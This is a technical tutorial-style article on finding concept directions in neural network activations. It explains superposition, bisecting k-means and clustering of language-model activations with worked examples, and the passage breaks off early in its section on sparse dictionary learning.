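# Finding concept directions in neural network activations with bisecting k-means, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

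## Activation vectors and concept directions

A neural network processes its input in stages, each producing a list of numbers called an activation vector, and the last list gives the answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate vectors represent. Some look for concept directions, which are directions in the space of these vectors associated with a property people can recognise, such as "bird's beak" in a photograph or "full stop at the end of a sentence" in a text. Researchers usually don't know in advance which properties a network has learned, so they use unsupervised methods, which need no labelled examples. Bisecting k-means sorts the vectors into groups of similar ones. Classical dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders (small extra networks trained for the purpose) instead rewrite each vector as a sum of a few parts. Researchers then have to check whether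 the directions proposed by these methods mean anything.

### From an input to a table of vectors

A layer is one stage of a neural network's computation. It takes the numbers from the previous stage and outputs new ones. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier with fifty layers, each layer's outputs form a grid over the image. Near the end of the network, the grid has 7 × 7 locations, each with 2,048 numbers, one per channel. A channel is a learned pattern detector that the layer applies at every location. The 2,048 numbers at one location form an activation vector. In general, a layer with H × W locations and C channels produces H × W activation vectors per image, each with C entries.

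Some vision papers call the activation vector at one image location a pointwise feature vector, or PFV. *Respect the model* (2024) introduced the name, and *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) used PFVs to analyse ResNet50 from its early layers to its class predictions.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model with one layer of 512 neurons, so a passage of 100 tokens gives 100 vectors of 512 numbers. Each vector depends on the context as well as the token, so the same word in two sentences gives two different vectors.

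Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, cut the picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, count these token vectors as PFVs too, but caution that each vector already contains information from the rest of the image, so its position in the grid may not be where the evidence is. For example, one unit that stood for "three" was active at seemingly arbitrary patches, while the evidence in one picture was in three round objects.

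### Why single neurons make poor units

A neuron is a single entry of the activation vector. Some neurons seem to stand for one concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property common to all of them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

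Neurons often respond to more than one pattern. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay that collects earlier evidence, cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them covers 25 possible relations.

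Two recent papers keep the neuron as the unit of analysis. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that sorts a neuron's activations into groups by meaning and explains each group. These explanations matched the neuron's behaviour better than one-pass explanations did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, and that neurons gave as compact a description as sparse autoencoders.

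Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the open model Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that matter together across millions of prompts. They found six neurons, in six different layers, that handle the choice of a vowel-initial word after "an". Deleting all six changed the model's predictions drastically, but deleting any one of them did almost nothing. Keeping the six and four general-purpose neurons while deleting the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers left most predictions nearly intact. However, a small group of neurons accounted for the contribution of even one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts.

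So the older papers probably underestimated neurons, at least in language models. But even in these favourable cases, the behaviour depends on several neurons together. For the other nine-tenths of prompts, Shilov and colleagues leave open whether their search missed the groups or the computation does not break down into a few neurons.

### Directions and superposition

Olah and colleagues define a direction as a linear combination of neurons in a layer. We can write it as a vector d of C numbers, one for each neuron, scaled to length 1. The product d·x = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + d_C x_C measures how far an activation vector x extends along d. A single neuron is the special case in which one entry of d is 1 and the others are 0, so a search over directions includes individual neurons as well as combinations of them.

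There are decent reasons to expect concepts to lie along directions, but no proof that they do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can use a concept that lies along a direction in one step. They also cite word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In some parts of a network, the individual entries of a vector have no special significance. For example, one could multiply the word vectors by an invertible matrix, undo this in the weights that follow, and have the same model with entirely different "neurons".

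Superposition is the idea that a layer with C dimensions represents more than C concepts, each with its own direction. At most C directions can all be at right angles to one another, so some of the concept directions must overlap, and measuring one concept also picks up some of the others. This interference can be small in high dimensions, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with C.

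Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to compress five features, their word for properties of the input, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposites. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

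To see why rarity matters, suppose five concept directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, numbered in order and spaced 72° apart. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and a threshold slightly above 0.31 gives the right answer. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their sum points along direction 2, so the absent concept 2 reads 0.62 while concepts 1 and 3 read only 0.19 each. A network can use this arrangement only if such combinations are rare.

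The case for superposition is less direct in large networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) starts from the fact that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far more features than neurons, but far fewer active features than neurons. This is plausible, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

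Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they do not prove that a model uses it either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though the model has not packed any extra directions into its space.

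### The task, and the words for its parts

An unsupervised search starts by running many inputs through the network and stacking one layer's activation vectors into a table with N rows and C columns. From this table, without labels, the method must find K candidate directions, which still have to be tested to see whether they correspond to concepts. If superposition is real, K should be larger than C. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim and colleagues used 50,000 rows per layer and eight directions per channel. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion rows and tried values of K from 512 to 131,072, with most of their detailed analysis at 4,096.

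A supervised method such as TCAV, an earlier technique for image classifiers, instead starts with examples of a concept that the user has collected, such as pictures of stripes, and finds the corresponding direction. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that take concepts as input from methods that produce them as output, and argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher cannot name the relevant concept beforehand.

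The full set of K directions is a dictionary, and each direction in it is an atom. To rebuild an activation vector from a dictionary, one writes

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K,

where the d's are the atoms, b is a fixed offset (which some methods leave out) and the coefficients f₁ to f_K are the code for x. When the method is clustering, the atoms are centroids, the means of the vectors in each group.

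The equation obscures a disagreement about what an activation vector contains. Clustering assigns each vector to exactly one group, which suits vectors dominated by one concept, while a sum allows for several concepts at once. Kim and colleagues say that a PFV, unlike a neuron, captures a single coherent concept, but they also write each PFV as a weighted sum of centroids, even though one centroid would be enough if that claim held strictly.

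### Earlier searches

Clustering was the earliest of these methods. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) clustered the internal activations of a small network trained on strings from an artificial grammar, and found that the activations held information about the whole path through the string so far.

In the better-known case, *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained a recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in with each new word, to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words. He encoded each of the 29 vocabulary words as a list of zeros with a single 1, in a different position for each word, so the encoding contained no information about which words were alike. After training, he saved the 150-number activation vector at each of about 27,000 word occurrences,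 averaged the vectors for each vocabulary word and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns, then split verbs by whether they take an object and nouns into animate and inanimate.

A colleague, Tony Plate, warned that averaging alone might produce these classes, even without learning, because words of one class tend to follow the same words. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual vectors. The tree was the same, and no occurrence of a word fell into another word's branch. This answers much of the worry, but he reports no comparison with an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the grouping came from learning. Elman also remarked that a single node may be uninterpretable in isolation, thirty years before *Zoom In*.

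Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, ran k-means on activation vectors from a middle layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, using pictures of vehicles. They called the centroids visual concepts and tested them as detectors for hand-labelled parts such as wheels and headlights. The centroids did fairly well, but classifiers trained on the labels did better. Combining votes from several visual concepts for each part beat those classifiers. This suggests that a centroid often picks out something smaller or vaguer than a part a person would name.

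Peng and colleagues trace early sparse autoencoders, trained directly on images, to 2011. The use of sparse autoencoders on language model activations grew rapidly in 2023, with work by Bricken and colleagues, among others.

### Three meanings of "sparse", and density

The literature uses "sparse" for at least three things, and arguments about which method suits which data easily slide from one to another.

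In the term "sparse autoencoder", sparse means that nearly all of a code's coefficients are zero, so a few atoms are enough to rebuild the vector. Elhage and colleagues instead call a feature sparse if it is rarely present. If each of many concepts is rare, few will be present at once, which is a reason to expect sparse codes.

A vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Elman uses the word this way for target outputs in which one entry out of 31 is on. Activation vectors can be sparse when a layer has just set its negative numbers to zero, but Kim and colleagues take their PFVs before that step. The number of zeros in a vector does not determine the number of zeros in its code. With the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the vector (3, 4) has no zero entries but needs only the atom (0.6, 0.8), with coefficient 5. The vector (0, 1) has a zero entry but needs both atoms. People may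 confuse the two kinds of sparsity partly because, as Wang and colleagues recount, Horace Barlow proposed sparse coding in neuroscience on the ground that few neurons are active at a time. If each neuron is an atom, the vector and its code are the same list of numbers.

Kim and colleagues choose bisecting k-means because they consider the space of PFVs "highly sparse and variably dense". By "sparse" they mean that the data populate the space thinly. Sparsity alone is a weak reason to prefer any method, because every realistic dataset is sparse in this sense. For example, halving each of 2,048 axes divides the space into 2²⁰⁴⁸ boxes, and 50,000 vectors leave practically all of them empty.

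The more substantial part of the claim is that the data are "variably dense", meaning that the number of activation vectors relative to a region's size differs greatly between regions. In 2,048 dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2²⁰⁴⁸, so in practice it is easier to compare vectors' distances from their neighbours than to count vectors per unit of volume. Kim and colleagues give the example of background features, which often cluster densely, and a bird's beak, which may occupy a broader and less dense area. Differences in how often a concept appears and how much its appearance varies could both produce this pattern. Sky appears in many photographs and one patch looks much like another, while beaks are rarer and vary with species, angle and light. A common concept can therefore have a lower density than a rare one if its appearance varies much more.

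## Preparing activations and clustering them with bisecting k-means

K-means groups vectors that are close together, so the clusters depend on which activation vectors researchers include and how they measure closeness.

### Choosing the layer and the vectors

The choice of layer limits what kinds of concepts clustering can find. Wang and colleagues clustered vectors from three stages of VGG-16 and found that clusters from later stages covered larger parts of the vehicles. They concentrated on the middle stage because its clusters were closest in size to the labelled parts. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) found that clusters in the lower layers of a twelve-layer language model mostly reflected the form of words, while clusters in the higher layers reflected meaning. No layer is best for every purpose, so researchers often cluster several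 layers separately.

A layer usually yields more vectors than a clustering program can handle, so researchers take a sample. Wang and colleagues took 100 random locations from each image. Kim and colleagues took one location per image, chosen with probability proportional to its contribution to the classifier's output, so that uninformative sky and grass wouldn't fill the sample. This weighting also changes the density of the data. A region that contains thousands of sky vectors in the full layer may be almost empty in their sample, so a claim about which regions are dense or sparse may be true only of the sample.

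Researchers commonly leave out the first token of each passage when working with language models. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at the first position cannot depend on context, so it is identical every time if every passage begins with the same start marker. In many models it is also far longer than the other vectors. Suppose 1,000 ordinary vectors lie at distance 1 from the mean and one extra vector lies at distance 100. The extra vector contributes 10,000 to the total squared distance, while the other 1,000 together contribute 1,000. A method that minimises squared distance will therefore isolate the outlier before it separates the rest into groups.

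Vision transformers also have a special token, the class token, which summarises the whole image. Kim and colleagues point out that it has no location in the image, so the usual method of interpreting a vector by looking at the patch it came from does not work. This is a reason to cluster class tokens separately.

### Subtracting the mean

The activation vectors in a layer often have a mean far from zero and all point in roughly the same direction. Sometimes this is partly because the layer sets negative values to zero, so no two of its vectors can be more than 90° apart.

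An offset shared by all the vectors hides differences between their directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

Subtracting the mean does not change the clusters if k-means uses Euclidean distance. If m is the mean, then (x − m) − (y − m) = x − y, so every distance stays the same. But it does change the direction of each centroid. Without the subtraction, a centroid points from zero to the middle of its cluster and includes whatever all the vectors have in common. Subtracting the mean removes this shared part, so the centroid points from the overall average to the middle of the cluster and shows how the cluster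 differs from the average.

The six vectors (1, 0), (1.2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1.2), (3, 3) and (3.2, 3) form three pairs, with centroids (1.1, 0), (0, 1.1) and (3.1, 3). The mean of all six is about (1.4, 1.37). The centroid (1.1, 0) points along the first axis, but subtracting the mean changes it to (−0.3, −1.37), which mostly reflects a second coordinate well below average.

Subtracting the mean matters when a researcher uses a cluster's centroid as a candidate direction and looks for the inputs that extend furthest along it. The cluster containing (1, 0) and (1.2, 0) has its centroid at (1.1, 0), but the input furthest in that direction is (3.2, 3), which belongs to a different cluster. Subtracting the mean from every vector moves the centroid to (−0.3, −1.37), and the two inputs furthest in that direction are then the cluster's own members.

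The drawback of subtracting the mean is that the mean depends on the dataset. In a table made only from photographs of vehicles, the mean contains whatever vehicles have in common, and subtracting it removes that from every centroid. Rebuilding the original activation vectors also requires adding the mean back, as the offset b.

### Scaling, and the choice of distance

Researchers may also scale each vector to length 1, as Wang and colleagues did. The main reason is that a concept's direction doesn't depend on length, so two vectors that differ only in length should count as the same. Scaling also stops long vectors from dominating the total squared distance. However, it discards length, which can carry information such as how strongly a concept is present, and it magnifies short vectors, which may be mostly noise.

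Once activations are scaled to length 1, the choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity makes little difference. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so the closest pair is also the most similar pair. But the mean of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they are all identical, so ordinary k-means on unit vectors is not quite the same as clustering by cosine similarity. Spherical k-means fixes this by rescaling each centroid to length 1 after every update. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a related method that also keeps vectors and centroids at length 1 but lets each vector belong partly to several clusters.

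If the activations share a large offset, one should subtract the mean before scaling them to unit length. Scaling first turns (10, 1) and (10, −1) into about (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), and a dataset of such vectors looks like one tight cluster.

### How k-means works

K-means divides the vectors into K clusters, aiming to minimise the total squared distance between each vector and the centroid of its cluster:

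J = Σₖ Σ ‖x − cₖ‖²,

where the inner sum runs over the vectors x in cluster k, and cₖ is their centroid. The algorithm starts with K guesses for the centroids, called seeds, and repeats two steps. It assigns each vector to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. Neither step can increase J, so the process eventually settles.

For example, suppose K = 2 and the seeds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (1, 0), (1.2, 0) and (3.2, 3) are assigned to the seed (1, 0). The vector (3, 3) is equally far from both seeds, so suppose it is assigned to (1, 0) too. The centroids move to (2.1, 1.5) and (0, 1.1), and the total squared distance is 13.06. Now (1, 0) and (1.2, 0) are closer to (0, 1.1), so they switch clusters. The centroids move to (3.1, 3) and (0.55, 0.55), the total falls to 2.48, and nothing changes after that.

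The process can also settle on a poor clustering. With K = 3, the best clusters are the three pairs, with a total of 0.06. But if the seeds are (3, 3), (3.2, 3) and any one of the other four vectors, those four stay in one cluster and the total never falls below 2.46. This happens for 4 of the 20 possible choices of three seeds.

Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004), in *Introduction to Data Mining*, list several remedies. One is to run k-means many times, though they warn that "probability is not on your side". Another is to start with more seeds than necessary and keep the most widely separated. Wang and colleagues used k-means++, another common remedy, which picks each new seed with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing seed. If (3, 3) is the first seed, the chance of picking (3.2, 3) next is 0.04 in 50.52, or less than one in a thousand. Tan and colleagues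 also recommend bisecting k-means, which they describe as less susceptible to the problem.

### Bisecting k-means step by step

Bisecting k-means divides one cluster into two at each step. *A Comparison of Document Clustering Techniques* (Steinbach, Karypis and Kumar, 2000), which Kim and colleagues cite for the method, gives the following procedure.

1. Put all the vectors in one cluster.
2. Choose a cluster to split.
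3. Split it with ordinary k-means, using K = 2. Do this several times with different seeds and keep the best split.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K clusters.

The best split is usually the one with the lowest total squared distance. Steinbach and colleagues instead kept the split with the highest average similarity between documents in the same cluster. The two criteria are closely related for vectors of length 1. A cluster of n unit vectors with centroid c has a total squared distance of n(1 − ‖c‖²), and ‖c‖² is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of members, including each vector paired with itself.

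With the six vectors, the total squared distance starts at 19.15. The first split separates (3, 3) and (3.2, 3) from the other four, which reduces the total to 2.48. The second splits those four into two pairs, which reduces it to 0.06. Each split comes out the same for every possible choice of two seeds. Flat k-means, which looks for all K clusters at once, fails on the same data for one in five choices of seeds.

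Scaling the vectors to length 1 changes the order of the splits. The vectors (3, 3) and (3.2, 3), which were far from the others, now lie between the other two pairs. The best first split now separates (0, 1) and (0, 1.2) from the rest, with a total of 0.56. The three final clusters are the same, but the tree is different, so a researcher who interprets the tree should check whether it stays the same under a different scaling.

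*Choosing the cluster to split in bisecting divisive clustering algorithms*, by Savaresi, Boley and colleagues, describes two other ways to split a cluster in two. One starts k-means from a random point and its mirror image on the other side of the centroid. The other needs no seeds and cuts the cluster through its centroid, at right angles to the direction in which the vectors vary most. This second method gives the same split every time, and on the paper's example of 2,000 points it gave nearly the same split as k-means.

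### Which cluster to split next

Bisecting k-means commonly splits the cluster with the most members, the cluster with the largest total squared distance, or every cluster in turn. Savaresi and colleagues describe another rule, based on the mean squared distance, which they say is the most common.

These rules can select different clusters. Suppose cluster A has 10,000 vectors with a mean squared distance of 0.1, cluster B has 2,000 with a mean of 0.8, and cluster C has 20 with a mean of 3. Their total squared distances are 1,000, 1,600 and 60. A has the most members, B has the largest total, and C has the largest mean, so each rule would split a different cluster. The total is the natural choice if the goal is to rebuild the vectors accurately, because splitting a cluster can reduce the overall error by at most that cluster's total. Splitting the cluster with the most members keeps the clusters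 similar in size, so more of them represent common concepts.

Splitting every cluster in turn gives a complete tree, but it divides clusters that are already tight. On the six vectors, the second round would separate (3, 3) from (3.2, 3), reducing the total by only 0.02. The number of clusters also doubles with every round, so reaching a K such as 1,000 means stopping partway through a round.

None of these rules depends on whether a cluster has two natural halves. Savaresi and colleagues give an example with two clusters. The first has 2,000 points and a mean squared distance of 0.53, but no obvious division. The second has 1,000 points and a mean of only 0.10, but clearly consists of two separate groups. The rules based on the number of members and on the mean both select the first cluster, and a rule based on the total would too.

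To choose which cluster to split next, the algorithm provisionally splits every cluster and scores each split. It projects the cluster's points onto the line along which the cluster was cut, and rescales each half so that its furthest point is at distance 1 from the centre. The score is the average variance within the halves divided by the average squared distance of the halves' means from the centre. It is near 0 for two tight, well-separated groups and 1/3 for points spread evenly along the line. The algorithm then splits the cluster with the lowest score. This takes some extra computation, but the algorithm can keep the provisional splits and use them later.

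The ratio is always 0 for a cluster of two vectors, because each half has only one member and so no variance. After the first split of the six vectors, the rule would therefore separate (3, 3) from (3.2, 3) rather than split the other four, whose ratio is 0.008. In practice, the rule needs a minimum cluster size.

Steinbach and colleagues found "little difference" between the rules for choosing which cluster to split when they clustered documents, and they split the largest cluster each time. It is unclear whether this holds for activation vectors, where density may vary more. Kim and colleagues do not state which rule they used, or whether they subtracted the mean or scaled the vectors, so their clusters would be hard to reproduce exactly.

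### Cost, and the tree

Each pass of flat k-means compares every vector with every centroid. With 50,000 vectors and 16,384 clusters, that is 819 million distances. Bisecting k-means compares each vector with only two centroids at a time. If the splits are even, it takes 14 levels of splitting to reach 16,384 clusters, and one pass at every level requires 2 × 50,000 × 14 = 1.4 million distances. Trying five splits of each cluster raises this to 7 million, less than a hundredth of the number for one pass of flat k-means. The advantage disappears if the splits are very uneven. If each one removes a single vector, the total is about 1.4 billion distances, even with one try per split.

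The splits also form a binary tree, so one run gives both coarse and fine divisions. For example, a run to 1,000 clusters includes a division into 100 along the way. Flat k-means has to be run separately for K = 100 and K = 1,000, and the 1,000 clusters need not nest inside the 100.

The tree provides more candidate directions. Each parent has a centroid, the average of its children's centroids weighted by size. The difference between two sibling centroids is another candidate, since it points from one group to the other. Subtracting the mean from the activations doesn't change this difference, because the common offset cancels out.

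### The evidence from documents

Steinbach and colleagues tested bisecting k-means on eight document collections. Each contained 690 to 3,204 documents, which people had sorted into 6 to 25 classes. They represented each document as a vector based on how often each word appeared in it. They compared the results with those of agglomerative clustering, which starts with each document in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters.

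Steinbach and colleagues measured how well each tree matched the labelled classes with the F-measure, which is 1 for a perfect match. Bisecting k-means beat the best agglomerative method on seven of the eight collections, by margins that ranged from almost nothing (0.5863 against 0.5859) to fairly large (0.7856 against 0.6963). On the eighth, it scored 0.8080 against 0.8528. They also report that it beat flat k-means in most cases and was only slightly worse in the others.

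Their explanation is that any two documents may share many words, so a document's nearest neighbour can easily belong to a different class. Agglomerative clustering begins by merging close neighbours and can't undo wrong merges. K-means compares each document with a centroid, which amounts to averaging its similarity to every document in the cluster, so a few misleading neighbours matter less.

This is a sensible explanation of why k-means beats agglomerative clustering, but it doesn't explain why bisecting k-means beats flat k-means. It also depends on how documents share words. Activation vectors come from a network that has already learned to place related inputs near one another, so their nearest neighbours might be much more reliable than those of documents.

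### Clustering the activations of language models

Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative clustering on BERT. They began with 250,000 sentences from news articles, containing about 5 million tokens. Agglomerative clustering needs the distance between every pair of vectors, which takes about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they had to discard most of the tokens. They removed function words, words that appeared only once and words that appeared more than ten times, which left about 210,000 vectors. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. They then merged clusters until 1,000 remained, using Ward's method, which at each step joins the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster means.

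Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 clusters from the last layer, looking at the words in their original sentences. They judged 243, or 87.1%, to be meaningful. Some were quite specific. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its sibling in the tree contained decimal numbers used for amounts of money. Another combined words for female relatives with "housekeeper" and "nanny", even where the sentence did not indicate anyone's sex. The annotators also looked at 187 pairs of sibling clusters and found that 142 formed a meaningful group when combined into their parent cluster.

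The 87.1% is encouraging, but the annotators could invent a new label for any cluster, which makes agreement easier than with a fixed list. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with standard linguistic categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same label. About 30% matched a part of speech, rising to 50% when they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, and 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation. The clusters that matched no category may be concepts that linguists have no tag for, or they may be mixtures.

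Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, asked whether an algorithm that needs less computation would do as well. They took a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech and divided its vectors into 600 clusters. They measured alignment, the percentage of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag, and coverage, the percentage of tags for which at least one such cluster exists. They considered only clusters with more than five different words, since smaller clusters would match a tag too easily.

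They also tested the Leaders algorithm, which reduces the number of vectors before agglomerative clustering. It goes through the vectors once, groups each vector with an earlier one if the two are close enough, and replaces each group with its centroid. The table shows the results for the last layer, but running time and memory are averaged over the last three layers.

| Method | Vectors | Alignment | Coverage | Time | Memory |
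|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Leaders, then agglomerative | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 9.0 hours | 14 GB |

On the same data, k-means had better alignment and equal coverage. It could also use all 906,000 vectors, which improved both alignment and coverage. Memory is probably the most important difference in practice, since 14 GB fits on an ordinary computer.

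K-means also beat agglomerative clustering on tags for meaning and syntax, though its advantage for syntax on the same data was small (70.5% against 67.2% alignment). The Leaders algorithm was slightly better than k-means on the syntax tags in two of the three layers. With another model, XLM-RoBERTa, the two algorithms were practically tied. K-means was therefore not always the best method, but these results do not justify using thirty times as much memory for an alternative.

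Discarding words to save memory can also reduce coverage. Hawasly and colleagues clustered a layer of Llama-2-7B, a larger language model, with and without words that appeared fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. Leaving these words out halved the data and reduced coverage from 55.6% to 28.9%. Dalvi and colleagues had used a stricter filter, so their clusters may have missed many of BERT's concepts.

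Two things call for caution about the comparison. First, the extra training on parts of speech pulls words with the same tag together, which probably makes the task easier for any clustering method. K-means reached only 27.5% alignment on Llama-2-7B, which had no such training. Second, Hawasly and colleagues tested flat k-means, not the bisecting version. Steinbach and colleagues compared the two on documents, but Dalvi, Hawasly and their colleagues did not compare them on activation vectors, and neither did Wang or Kim. The case for using bisecting k-means on activations therefore rests on its lower compute requirements, the tree it produces and the results on documents.

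### Choosing the number of clusters

The total squared distance can't determine K on its own, because it keeps falling as K grows and reaches zero when every vector has its own cluster. Two common ways to choose K are the elbow method, which uses the point where the total stops falling quickly, and the silhouette score, which compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Dalvi and colleagues tried both and found neither reliable. They chose K = 1,000 because it didn't produce many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or with fewer than five different words. Hawasly and colleagues relied on this work when they chose K = 600.

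One can choose K by testing several values on a task with known answers. Wang and colleagues tried 64, 128, 256 and 512 clusters and picked the number that worked best for detecting parts of vehicles, typically about 200 for each type. They also tried starting with too many clusters and merging those that were spread out and close to another cluster. They found such pairs with the Davies–Bouldin index, which divides the combined spread of two clusters by the distance between their centroids. Merging made little difference. For landmarks on cars, such as wheels and the corners of the windscreen, the average precision was 0.48 without merging and 0.45 with it, compared with 0.38 for single channels.

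Kim and colleagues used eight directions per channel for every method they compared, so all the dictionaries were the same size. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves very few vectors per cluster. In the last layers of ResNet50, K is 8 × 2,048 = 16,384, so the average cluster has only three vectors.

### How it goes wrong

The most basic problem is that a bad early split is permanent. For example, the six one-dimensional vectors −3, −3, −0.5, 0.5, 3 and 3 form three natural clusters, the left, middle and right pairs, with a total squared distance of 0.5. But the best split into two clusters separates the middle pair, giving a total of 8.33, compared with 9.5 for splitting off an outer pair. The next split then separates −0.5 from the two vectors at −3, for example, which only reduces the total to 4.17. Trying more seeds doesn't help, because the harmful split is the best one available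 at that stage.

A simple repair is to run flat k-means on all the vectors, starting from the final centroids. In this example, 0.5 moves into the cluster with −0.5, and the total falls to 0.5. However, the clusters no longer fit the tree. The repair also does not help if the algorithm has continued to four clusters, because −0.5 and 0.5 then each have their own centroid and nothing moves.

The same mechanism can put a single word on both sides of a split. If the occurrences of a word form one broad group, a cut through that group produces two centroids for one concept. However, the split can also be meaningful. In BERT, for example, it separates decimal numbers that look alike but serve different purposes. To tell the two cases apart, one can read the sentences on each side and rerun the algorithm with different seeds or a different sample. If the boundary moves each time, it is probably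 arbitrary.

Another possible failure is one giant cluster surrounded by very small ones. This is a particular danger in high dimensions, where cutting a large cloud in half barely reduces the total squared distance. If 50,000 vectors are spread equally in 2,048 directions, a cut through the middle reduces the spread in only one direction, which removes about 0.03% of the total. A typical vector accounts for 0.002%, so isolating a single vector that is four or five times as far from the mean as usual can reduce the total by more. The algorithm may then remove outliers one at a time, while the giant cluster remains the largest and is always the next to split. Real activation vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so splitting them evenly reduces the total more. Leaving out the first token, subtracting the mean and scaling to length 1 also help, because they remove the extreme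 distances.

Very small clusters also appear when K is large compared with the number of vectors, as in the last layers of ResNet50. A centroid of only two or three vectors keeps most of their accidental features. Some quality measures give good scores to such clusters, because a cluster with one member has no spread. Setting a minimum size would remove them, but a cluster of three vectors may be the only evidence of a rare concept. Collecting more vectors is a better test, since the cluster for a real concept should gain members as the sample grows.

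## Learning a sparse dictionary

In k-means, an activation vector that combines two concepts has to be assigned either to the cluster for one of them or to a cluster of similar combinations. Dictionary learning can represent the vector as a weighted sum of both concepts' directions.

### The objective

The model for one activation vector x is

x = Vu + error,

where the columns of V are the K atoms and u is the code, with coefficients u₁ to u_K. The product Vu is the same weighted sum of atoms as before, without the offset b. To find the code for a given dictionary, Kim and colleagues minimise

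½‖x − Vu‖² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + … + |u_K|).

The first term is half the squared error, and the second is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, weighted by λ. Minimising their sum over the coefficients is known in statistics as the Lasso. Dictionary learning adds up the same quantity over all the activation vectors and minimises it over the atoms as well as the coefficients. The atoms need a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

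The sum of the coefficients' absolute values is easier to minimise than the number of nonzero coefficients, and penalising it sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Finding the code with the fewest nonzero coefficients is NP-hard, as Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein note in *K-SVD* (2006), so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

The drawback is that the Lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Suppose the dictionary has one atom of length 1 and the activation vector equals that atom. With λ = 0.2, the objective for a positive coefficient u is ½(1 − u)² + 0.2u, which is lowest at u = 0.8, leaving an error of 0.2. The objective there is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, compared with 0.2 at u = 1, which reconstructs the vector exactly. In general, with a single unit-length atom, the Lasso moves the activation's component along the atom towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if its magnitude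 is less than λ.

So a relative reconstruction error of 20% doesn't mean the right atom is missing. A common fix is to keep the atoms the Lasso selected and refit their coefficients without the penalty.

### Solving for the codes

When atoms overlap, the coefficient of one affects the coefficients of the others. For example, the vector (2.6, 0.8) is twice the atom (1, 0) plus the atom (0.6, 0.8).

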